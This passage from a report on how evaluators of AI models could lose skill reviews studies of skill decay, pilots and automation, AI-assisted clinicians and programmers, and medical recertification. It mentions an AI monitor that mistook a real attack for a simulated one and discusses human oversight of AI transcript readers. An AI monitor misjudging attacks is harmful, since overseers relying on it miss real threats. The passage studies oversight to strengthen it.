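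Open-ended plans are much harder to judge. No evaluator can carry out a plan for a biological attack to see whether it would work, so RAND had experts score such plans for feasibility. If a model's plan goes beyond what those experts know, their scores could be too high or too low, and no experiment would correct them. Evaluators can check some parts separately, by testing a laboratory step on a harmless organism or recalculating a quantity. They can also remove one source of bias by having specialists score the plans without knowing whether a person or a model produced each one.

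Such checks still leave out much of what makes a plan good. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a calculation with a definite answer late in their work, after choosing a worthwhile question and finding a way to make it calculable. They think current models are weaker at those earlier choices, but admit that this is an impression they can't quantify. Someone planning an attack also has to choose a method, decide which obstacles matter and know when to change course. A model could do well on every step that evaluators can test and still write a plan that would fail, or do badly on some of those steps but find a way to avoid them.

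## Studies of how skills fade when they are not used

The judges in those experiments made mistakes because they lacked knowledge or time. An evaluator can also lose an ability she once had. Psychologists have studied this loss for more than a century with one basic experiment. They train people on a task, test them, keep them away from the task for weeks or months, then test them again and measure skill decay as the drop in performance between the two tests.

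In some of the earliest experiments, researchers tested themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes a researcher who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for about two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another tested his own typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. These researchers did worse at first than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill much faster than they had learned it.

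Quick relearning makes decay hard to measure, because people get practice while being retested. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt by more than two feet and lands the rest close to the hole. The average of ten putts looks fine despite the bad first one, but someone giving chest compressions may not have time to improve. An evaluator returning from a long break has the same problem if the first transcript she reads is the one that matters.

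### How much people lose

Researchers usually express the loss as an effect size:

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means the average person's score has dropped to a level that only 16% of the group scored below when training ended.

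The best-known summary of these experiments is a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Arthur and colleagues from 1998. It covered 53 articles and found losses ranging from almost nothing on the day of training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. At −1.4, the average person would do about as well as someone at the 8th percentile when training ended. Tatel also tabulates the results by length of gap, with figures that differ slightly from that range:

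| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

According to the table, people lost more in a week than in one to three months. Forgetting doesn't normally reverse itself, so the rows must differ in other ways, probably in the tasks people had learned. For example, some of the experiments used lists of nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis with only physical skills, the loss of accuracy within a week was just 0.13. The often-quoted figure for more than a year depends on three results. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a 2010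 meta-analysis of research relevant to workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between loss and the length of the gap.

Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills with a physical component, such as suturing or flying. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

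In Tatel's dissertation, which analysed nearly the same data, the line for accuracy is roughly

d = −0.25 − 0.08 × months

After a year without use, a skill would decline by about 1.2 standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation, which takes 9 to 12 months, would move someone from the 90th percentile of the newly trained group to about the 61st.

These averages are a poor basis for setting a retraining date. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the differences between the accuracy results, so what people learned and how they learned it matter much more. In more than a quarter of all the results, people did better after the gap, often because the gap was short and the second test served as more training. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in the main analysis were longer than a year, and 44% were shorter than a week.

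### Which skills fade and what slows the loss

In the 1998 meta-analysis, people lost more on tasks that mainly required thinking (−1.15) than on physical tasks (−0.75). They also lost more accuracy (−1.02) than speed (−0.33), although Tatel's larger dataset shows no statistically clear difference between their rates of loss. People can also trade speed for accuracy, or accuracy for speed. Tatel found 16 results in which, after a gap of more than a week, people had apparently improved on one measure but got worse on the other. An institute that tracked only how many transcripts its evaluators read per day could therefore conclude that they had kept their skill when they were actually reading less carefully.

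The evidence conflicts on whether harder skills fade faster. Tatel found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones. But *Surgery and technical skill decay* (2025), a review of 41 studies by de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, found that skill at the harder parts of an operation tends to fade more. In one of those studies, medical students who had practised keyhole surgery could still grasp and clip as well as before after 11 weeks, but their knot tying had got worse. Neither review settles the question, but one possible explanation is that people usually spend longer learning complex tasks, which would help them retain the skill if the extra practice were enough to master it.

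Practising a skill beyond the point of competence, which psychologists call overlearning, may slow its loss. A 1992 meta-analysis found a moderate benefit (d = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed didn't report enough information to tell how much extra practice people had done.

Spreading practice out has better support. In one experiment in the surgical review, 145 medical students had the same six training sessions on different schedules. A month later, those who had trained once a day, every other day or once a week did better than those who had trained three times a day. After six months, only the once-a-day group was still clearly ahead of the three-a-day group. *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* (Cepeda et al., 2006) reviewed 317 experiments on memory for words and facts and found that the longer people need to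 remember material, the longer the best interval between study sessions. Someone who needs to remember a technique next year should therefore space sessions further apart than someone who needs it next week.

Skills also fade more slowly when people use them occasionally. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by about 0.06 standard deviations less per month when people had some chance to perform the task during the gap. Sometimes this chance was just an earlier test, so testing people's skills may itself help maintain them.

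A study of US Navy medics suggests that even one refresher can help people retain a skill much better. The medics were trained in an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. Of those who returned after six months, 32% still met the standard, compared with 14% of those who returned after twelve months. Of those who had one refresher and returned after two years, 60% met it. The percentages imply groups of only 22, 14 and 10 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

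### Surgery and resuscitation

Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, followed up medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in sewing under magnification. Of the 30 students, 25 returned a year later, none with more than an hour of practice in the meantime. They again put 12 stitches in a slit in a silicone tube 6 millimetres wide. One researcher scored videos of the stitching without knowing which test each came from.

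The median time had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and the median number of errors from 42 to 56. Schildt and colleagues also calculated how much of the benefit of training had survived:

share retained = 1 − (median loss over the year / median gain from training)

The students kept 76% of their gain in speed (1 − 6.1/25.6), 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their improvement in a rating of technique. The figure for errors is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 25% to 92%. The students lost about a quarter of their gain in speed over a year, while the average in Tatel and Ackerman's meta-analysis implies a loss of nearly half.

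After a break of about five minutes, the students did the task again. They were as fast as they had been at the end of the course, but their technique was still worse. Part of the apparent loss may have come from the lack of a warm-up a year later, since the students had warmed up with six stitches before the earlier tests. A single refresher attempt might likewise restore an evaluator's speed before it restores the quality of her work.

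Experienced people seem to keep established skills better. In the surgical review, trainee urologists lost more accuracy than experts during a six-week break from robotic surgery. But experience doesn't stop people from forgetting a newly learned technique. Six consultant orthopaedic surgeons who specialised in the lower limb improved at a shoulder repair by practising on a simulator, but six months later they had retained no significant part of the improvement. A veteran evaluator who learns a new elicitation method for one project may forget it just as easily.

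Resuscitation is closer to evaluators' work in one respect, because people need the skill rarely and without warning. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they qualified in it. In *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies of ways to improve such training. People generally retained more from spaced training than from a single session. In one randomised trial, nursing students whose training was spaced out were better at compressing the chest to the right depth three months later.

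The studies differed too much for Lee to combine their results, and only three had a low risk of bias, though these included two trials of training schedules. Lee also found that trainees compressed the chest more accurately when they got feedback as they practised, probably because it is hard to judge the depth of one's own compressions. Evaluators find it even harder to judge their own performance because they seldom learn what they missed, so they could read transcripts every day without noticing that they were getting worse.

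### Pilots and automation

Automation does much of the flying for airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether pilots could still do that work themselves. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and turned off parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

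The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. While descending towards the airport without the aids, they strayed too far from their assigned speed 15% of the time and from their assigned altitude 10% of the time, compared with 8% and 2% with the autopilot on. With so few pilots, these differences weren't statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one made no significant errors. All but one could still tune the older radio equipment, but four failed to start a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

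Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 mentioned it, but only 11 checked it against another instrument, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 came close to stalling. Pilots who had practised such failures in their airline's regular training did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

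About every two minutes during the flights, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally, or something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and took longer to recover from the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. The data also fit the simpler explanation that some people are less attentive than others whether or not the automation is on.

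A more basic limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. In a 1971 experiment that partly fills this gap, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments and tested them before and after four months without flying. The trainees retained their control of the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies are good evidence that thinking skills need more frequent practice than handling skills. Pilots' recency rules also reflect this distinction.

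### Skills handed to AI

The most widely discussed evidence that AI can weaken an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy. A study of four centres in Poland, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, measured how often 19 very experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the doctors used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

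The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study wasn't randomised, so something other than the doctors' exposure to AI might have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the centres' total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma in three months. If AI was the cause, a better explanation is that they had become used to the software directing their attention and searched less carefully without it. More practice might not correct that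 habit unless the doctors also changed how they searched.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial on learning a new skill rather than keeping an old one. The trial gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, the skills people need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code, partly because programmers can easily look up syntax.

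The developers with AI did not finish significantly faster and learned less. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. They also watched recordings of every participant and identified six ways of using the assistant:

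| How the developer used AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

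The last row is weak evidence that this way of using AI helps people learn, because the 26 developers in the AI group chose their own approach, and dividing them six ways leaves about four in each. The more curious developers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand a task over, but he criticizes the trial. About half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and the rest were 25% faster than the group without AI. The assistant was GPT-4o, already an old model. He also argues that someone who learns less from each task might learn more overall by completing more tasks. If the trial's scores are a rough measure of learning, AI users would have to complete about a third more tasks to learn as much as the other group (67/50 ≈ 1.34), and each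 task would have to teach them something different. The trial didn't test this, and its instruction to work as fast as possible gave participants little reason to study the library.

Two other studies suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on how people use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite contests. The researchers suggest that contests without AI select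 people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

No published study appears to have tested AI evaluators, waited, and tested them again. Most of the research concerns novices and physical tasks, and Tatel and Ackerman excluded skills that involve no movement. Much of the evidence about professionals returning to work is opinion, even for surgeons. Gawad, Allen and Fowler (2019), in *Decay of Competence with Extended Research Absences During Residency Training*, found five studies of trainee surgeons who had taken time out for research. In all five, researchers asked people how much skill they thought the trainees had lost. The monthly rates of loss therefore shouldn't be applied to evaluators.

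The pilots are the closest comparison to an evaluator who has a model read her transcripts. Like them, she still works every day and knows how to operate her tools, but she may stop following the agent's progress through a test and asking whether its next step makes sense. The pilots noticed nearly every failed instrument but often didn't work out what had failed or avoid the consequences. An evaluator in the same condition would notice that a run looked odd, then accept the explanation given by the model that read the transcript. The analogy rests on 16 people in a simulator, but both jobs involve supervising a system that is usually right.

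Evaluators may not need to keep every skill. One who forgets the syntax for starting a test run can look it up or ask a model, much as Shen and Tamkin assumed of programmers. Losing the ability to judge what a transcript means matters more, even if AI reads transcripts better than people do, because someone has to notice when the AI reader is wrong, as when Anthropic's monitor mistook a real attack for a simulated one.

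Evaluators could protect that skill without much effort by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves and writing down their conclusions before they look at the AI's. If they read the AI's summary first, they would only be checking its answer. Comparing the two sets of conclusions would also give evaluators some of the feedback they otherwise lack, though it wouldn't reveal anything that both had missed. To stay practiced at writing tests, they could likewise draft a few tasks by hand every month before asking a model for more. The research on spacing suggests that short, regular sessions would do more good than an annual course.

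An institute could also measure the loss directly by testing evaluators on a fixed set of old transcripts, then randomly assigning half the evaluators to work with an AI reader for six months. It would then test everyone without AI on a different set of equal difficulty from the same period. Using old transcripts would distinguish skills that have faded from skills that have become outdated as models changed.

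The main obstacle is that the trial would need so many evaluators. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/d² people. Detecting half a standard deviation would therefore take 64 evaluators per group, or 128 in total, which is several times the size of AISI's technical team in 2024. Adjusting for each person's first score would reduce the number, but several institutes would probably still have to run the trial together.

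## Career records of doctors and engineers, and the effect of recertification

Doctors' career records can show what happens to people who keep practicing as their knowledge becomes outdated, whereas psychologists who study skill decay follow people who have stopped using a skill. Most doctors treat patients for decades while drugs, tests and guidelines change. AI evaluators are in a similar position, though medicine changes far more slowly than AI. The records cover thousands of doctors and millions of patients, but the comparisons between older and younger doctors, and between recertified and exempt ones, are not randomized.

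### Performance by years in practice

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 59 articles that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the care they gave. Of the 62 evaluations in these articles, 32 found that more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and another 13 found that they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Only two found that performance improved with experience on any measure without later declining.

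The pattern was most consistent for knowledge, where all 12 studies found a decline. In one of them, researchers asked 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. Older doctors who still trusted lidocaine probably showed obsolescence rather than skill decay, because they remembered what they had learned but it was no longer true.

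Years in practice are a poor way to pick out the doctors who have fallen behind. In a study of 289 internists (specialists in adult medicine), the correlation between exam performance and years since certification was about −0.3, so time since certification explained only about 9% of the variation in their exam scores.

Choudhry and colleagues counted studies instead of pooling their results, because the studies used too many different measures. A count gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large one. The strongest study of patient deaths in the review covered 39,007 heart attack patients and found that mortality rose by 0.5% (standard error 0.27%) for each year since the doctor graduated, a result of borderline statistical significance.

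A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covers research published from 2004 to 2020. Of its 63 evaluations, 43% found that experienced doctors did at least partly better, 35% found no link, and 22% found that they did at least partly worse, compared with 73% in the earlier review. The difference may be partly because the reviews covered different outcomes. The favourable results in the later review were clearest for patient safety, particularly in surgery, while much of the earlier review concerned knowledge and guidelines. Surgery depends on manual skill and experience of complications, which become outdated more slowly than knowledge of recommended drugs.

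The evidence conflicts even for surgeons. *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) found that patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though the differences were inconsistent and often not significant. But *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a meta-analysis, found 14% higher mortality among patients of the oldest surgeons than among patients of middle-aged ones. Heybati and colleagues also found three studies of non-surgical care, in which patients of younger doctors tended to do better.

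### Patient deaths and the number of patients a doctor sees

The best of the studies on non-surgical care, *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017), used 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over to compare hospitalists of different ages within the same hospital. Hospitalists are doctors who treat only inpatients and work in scheduled shifts. Which one a patient gets depends mostly on when the patient arrives, so the comparison comes close to a randomized experiment.

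After adjustment for patient differences, 10.8% of patients treated by doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 or over. If the doctors' age caused the difference between the youngest and oldest groups, there would be one extra death for every 77 patients treated by the oldest group instead of the youngest.

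The pattern depended on how many patients a doctor saw. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each additional ten years of the doctor's age raised the odds of a patient dying by 19%. From a death rate of 11.1%, the overall average, that would be an increase to about 12.9%. Among doctors with more than about 200 admissions a year, age made no detectable difference (an increase of 1%, with an interval from −1% to 3%).

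Steady practice may keep doctors up to date, but cause and effect could also run the other way. Tsugawa and colleagues point out that doctors whose skills are declining may choose to see fewer patients, or their hospitals may encourage them to. If practice does keep skills current, an institute would have more reason to worry about a former evaluator who now manages a team and tests one model a year than about its longest-serving evaluators.

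The study also can't show that any individual doctor got worse. For each doctor,

years since training = year of observation − year of training

All the observations came from 2011 to 2014, so doctors who had trained 30 years earlier had also learned the methods of that time. Hospital medicine only became a recognised specialty in the 1990s, and many of the older doctors had probably started out in primary care. Today's younger hospitalists may therefore stay as good as they are now. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that as doctors get older, their memory may weaken, but they also gain experience with patients, and some specialise and lose broader skills. To separate these influences, researchers would have to follow the same people for years.

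### How quickly technical skills lose value

Technical occupations change faster than medicine. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) measured changes in job skills by comparing what American employers asked for in 2007 and 2019, using 22.7 million online vacancies. They counted a skill as new if it had appeared or become at least 20 times as common, and as old if it had disappeared or become at most a fifth as common.

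By 2019, 47% of vacancies in computing and mathematics required at least one new skill, compared with 29% of all vacancies. About 16% of the computing and mathematics vacancies from 2007 had required a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as the animation software Adobe Flash. About 41% of computing and engineering vacancies required a new skill, whether they were for beginners or for people with 12 or more years of experience.

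Deming and Noray model a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker's earnings in year t are

w × [H + (t − 1) × a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the rate of pay in that career, H is the skill the worker brings from education, a is the skill gained each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose, as an illustration, that a worker gains a tenth of her starting skill every year. If 2% of her tasks change each year, her value keeps rising for about 39 years. If 5% change, it peaks after about nine. If 10% change, it falls from the beginning, because she can't learn as fast as her knowledge expires. The model is harsh, since it takes the same share off everything the worker knows, including general judgement that may last. But it explains how experience can be valuable in one occupation and nearly worthless in another, even if people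 learn equally well in both.

Earnings fit the model fairly well. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than a comparison group of other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. This relative decline was tied to technical jobs, since the advantage grew with age among people with such degrees who worked in other fields. People who scored higher on an aptitude test were more likely than others to start in technical jobs, but no more likely to be in them by 40. If evaluation follows the same pattern, institutes may lose many of their fastest learners to work in which knowledge accumulates.

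Pay is only an indirect measure of competence, though, and many workers replace an obsolete skill quickly. Deming and Noray cite research which found that demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash, but Flash programmers' wages didn't suffer because they soon learned other tools.

### Recertification in the United States

An American doctor needs a state licence to practise. Board certification is a separate credential showing that a doctor has met the standards of a specialty, and many hospitals and insurers expect it. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) originally granted certificates for life. Since 1990 it has issued certificates that expire, and doctors have to take part in the Maintenance of Certification programme to keep them.

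In the traditional version, a doctor goes to a test centre every ten years and answers up to 240 questions in a day of eight to ten hours. Doctors also collect points for approved learning activities, currently 100 every five years according to ABIM's *Making it easier to understand MOC* (2026). A doctor who fell behind soon after passing the exam could go undetected for most of a decade. If doctors fell behind at random times, the average delay before the next exam would be five years.

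In 2014 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) added requirements that doctors had to meet every two years, and internists "went into open revolt" (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, *Board Certification*, 2017). Critics objected to the cost and said there was no proof that patients benefited. Researchers estimated in 2015 that the programme would cost $5.7 billion over ten years, about 90% of it in doctors' time. Opponents founded a rival, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), which asks certified doctors to log hours of continuing education instead of passing another exam.

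ABIM apologised in February 2015 and suspended the requirement that doctors assess their own practice, for example by reviewing how they treated patients with diabetes. It kept the knowledge exam. The self-assessment was the part of the programme closest to a test of performance, and doctors had found it especially burdensome.

The board then made the exam shorter and more frequent. In 2018 it introduced a lower-stakes test, which more than 6,000 doctors took that year (ABIM, 2018). In 2022 it launched the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which gives doctors 30 questions every quarter. They can answer anywhere with an internet connection, have five minutes for each question, and get an explanation and references after each answer. ABIM's *Assessment Options* requires them to open at least 500 of the 600 questions offered over five years. They pass or fail at the end of that period.

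The newer format can take more time than the old exam, up to about ten hours a year instead of one long day per decade. Doctors still prefer it, and ABIM reported in 2026 that 85% of those due for assessment had chosen it. It also suits a changing field better, because the board can ask about a new guideline within months, and a doctor who answers wrongly finds out immediately. Other American boards have made similar changes, and their shared standards now require a decision on each doctor at least every five years, according to ABMS, their umbrella organisation.

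ABIM made another concession in January 2025, when it dropped a rule that doctors had to earn some points every two years. Alan Dow, a professor of medicine quoted in Healio's *‘We’re listening’: ABIM axes ‘confusing’ MOC program requirement* (2025), welcomed the change, partly because the points seemed to him less valuable than the more rigorous questions.

The dispute over ABIM's recertification requirements continues. Four cardiology societies announced plans for their own certification process, as MDedge's *Heart societies ready to split from ABIM over long-standing MOC disputes* reports. In October 2026, NBPAS was using its *Featured News* to urge doctors to support its recognition by the body that accredits American specialist training. In July 2026, a federal court let a monopoly claim against ABIM proceed. AOA, the osteopathic doctors' association that brought the case, is challenging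 an ABIM policy on attestations, so the ruling doesn't settle whether recertification works.

### What happened when doctors had to recertify

Doctors who already had lifetime certificates kept them after the 1990 change, which created a natural experiment. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compares 956 internists certified in 1991, who had to complete the programme in 2001, with 974 certified in 1989, who were exempt. The two groups certified only two years apart, so they differed little in age or training.

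The researchers, most of whom worked for ABIM, followed the doctors' elderly patients from before the deadline to after it. They estimated

effect = (change among patients of doctors who had to recertify) − (change among patients of exempt doctors)

One outcome was hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. These rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients a year for doctors who had to recertify, and from 37.0 to 61.4 for exempt doctors. Both groups' patients were getting older, so the effect of recertification has to be estimated from the difference between the two increases. That difference was 23.9 − 24.4 = −0.5 before adjustment and 0.1 after it, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.9 for the adjusted figure. The requirement therefore probably changed these admissions by no more than about 3% in either direction.

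Annual costs per patient rose by $167 less among doctors who had to recertify, or about 2.5% of the average. These doctors may have ordered fewer useless tests or less of the care that patients needed. *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), an interview about the study, stresses that the results neither support nor rule out an effect on quality.

In the same issue of *JAMA*, a medical journal, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues published a smaller comparison, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*. It covered 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime certificates at four hospitals for military veterans. The study found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care, such as control of blood pressure. Paul Teirstein, the cardiologist who founded NBPAS,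 said the result "completely and simply supports our position" that the programme has no effect on quality of care.

That goes further than the data allow. For one heart drug, the interval for the odds of correct use ran from 43% lower to 90% higher, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. The doctors with lifetime certificates had also certified earlier. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but the certification date largely determined who was exempt from recertifying, so no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of time.

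Newer research mostly examines whether doctors who know more give better care. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 internists, grouped by their scores in the first year of the quarterly questions. Of the patients whose internists scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one of 25 services that rarely help, compared with 31.0% for the bottom quarter. Most of the difference came from two tests, one for thyroid hormone and one for prostate cancer in men aged 75 and over.

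ABIM defends its programme by citing a growing body of evidence of this kind, while its critics cite the comparisons from 2014. Both could be right, because better-informed doctors may give better care even if compulsory tests teach them little. Jonathan Vandergrift, the ABIM researcher who led the 2026 study, says the next step is to see whether doctors whose scores improve later order fewer of these services. In a survey, 95% of respondents said they had learned from the questions and 73% said they had changed their care or intended to, but self-reported learning is weak evidence.

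### Revalidation in the United Kingdom

Since December 2012, British doctors who want to keep their licence to practise have had to go through revalidation, which is run by the General Medical Council (GMC) and doesn't require them to resit an exam. Once a year the doctor meets an appraiser, usually another doctor, and brings evidence about all their work, including training, efforts to improve care, serious incidents and complaints. At least once every five years this must include feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor called a responsible officer reviews the appraisals and any concerns from the workplace, then recommends that the GMC renew the licence or defer the decision, or reports that the doctor hasn't engaged with the process. The GMC makes the final decision and can withdraw the licence.

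The process looks at a doctor's actual work, which a written exam can't do, but it relies heavily on evidence the doctor selects. A doctor who doesn't know that a treatment is outdated is unlikely to bring it up. An AI evaluator's appraisal would have the same weakness, because she couldn't describe the capabilities she had missed.

A group of universities evaluated revalidation for the GMC by surveying and interviewing doctors and studying appraisals, and reported in 2018. Revalidation had made annual appraisal routine, but fewer than half of the doctors surveyed said their latest appraisal had led them to change anything about their practice or learning. The researchers couldn't establish whether patients were better off. The rules applied to every licensed doctor, so there was no exempt group like the one in the American study.

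An analysis published in 2019 followed about 19,000 senior hospital doctors in England. After revalidation began, those still waiting for their first recommendation were about 2.3 times as likely to stop practising in the National Health Service, at any given time, as doctors had been before it. Death rates among the patients of doctors who left were not significantly different from those among the patients of doctors who stayed, so this comparison gives no evidence that the scheme was removing the weakest doctors. Other changes in the same years, such as less generous pension tax rules, may explain some of the departures.

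### Engineers and hours of study

In the United States, a licensed professional engineer usually passes technical exams once, at the start of a career. Most states then require continuing education to renew the licence, commonly about 15 hours a year, which can include courses, conferences and teaching. Engineers keep their own records and the state board audits a sample of them, but nobody checks whether the engineers learned anything.

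No published study appears to show that required continuing-education hours make engineers' work safer or more accurate. Researchers could compare states that require the hours with the few that don't, such as California. But serious structural failures are rare and have many causes, so even a useful rule might have no detectable effect on the record.

Evidence on whether courses work comes mainly from medicine. A 2021 Cochrane review, which combined trials of educational meetings for health professionals, found that a typical meeting raised compliance with recommended practice by about 7 percentage points. The effect on patients' health was smaller. Researchers had designed these courses to change a particular practice, whereas an engineer can meet the quota with any convenient course.

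What people do after a course also seems to matter. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) describes a course in bedside ultrasound that raised doctors' median scores for four uses of the technique from 36 to 72 points. Eight months later the scores had fallen by only two to seven points, and the doctors were using ultrasound much more often than before the course. By contrast, family doctors who had one hour of training on melanoma managed cases significantly worse a year later than just after the session, though researchers could follow up only 30% of them. Neither study is strong, but an institute that counted hours would credit evaluators for both kinds of course, whether or not the skills lasted.

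Main and Anderson reviewed the evidence for recency rules and found no consensus on how long someone can be away from practice before a regulator should test them. In one American programme for doctors returning to practice, only 15 of 62 were ready with little or no further education. Doctors who had been away longer did worse, but so did older doctors, and a programme like this may attract people who already doubt their skills.

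### Separating the scheme from the people who take part

Comparing people who join a voluntary scheme with people who don't will usually make the scheme look good. Doctors who choose to recertify may be more conscientious, work in better hospitals or have more time to study, so their patients could do better even if the doctors learned nothing from the exam.

Compulsory schemes have a similar problem if people can leave. Suppose an institute has ten evaluators, of whom eight find 60% of planted flaws and two find 30%. The average is 54%. If the two weaker evaluators resign rather than requalify, the average rises to 60% although nobody has improved. The institute may welcome the change, but it would be wrong to credit the training. If the two who left were its only virologists, it could now miss more biological capabilities. The British figures suggest that the people who leave may not be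 the weaker ones.

The comparison of doctors certified in 1989 and 1991 largely avoids the first problem because it groups doctors by whether they had to recertify, not by whether they did. An institute could do better by drawing lots to decide which evaluators start a new requirement this year and which start next year. It would test both groups at the end of the first year and count any dropouts in the group they were assigned to.

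### Testing knowledge and testing performance

Regulators mostly test knowledge or count hours, because both are easier than measuring how well people do their jobs. American research suggests that knowledge tests are a better substitute than they might seem. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of predicting how newly trained doctors' hospital patients would do. Patients of doctors with exam scores in the top quarter were about 8% less likely to die within a week than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors didn't predict deaths. Supervisors tend to rate nearly everyone similarly, and they may not notice gaps in knowledge that they share with the doctors they rate. An institute that relied on managers' impressions of its evaluators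 could have the same problem.

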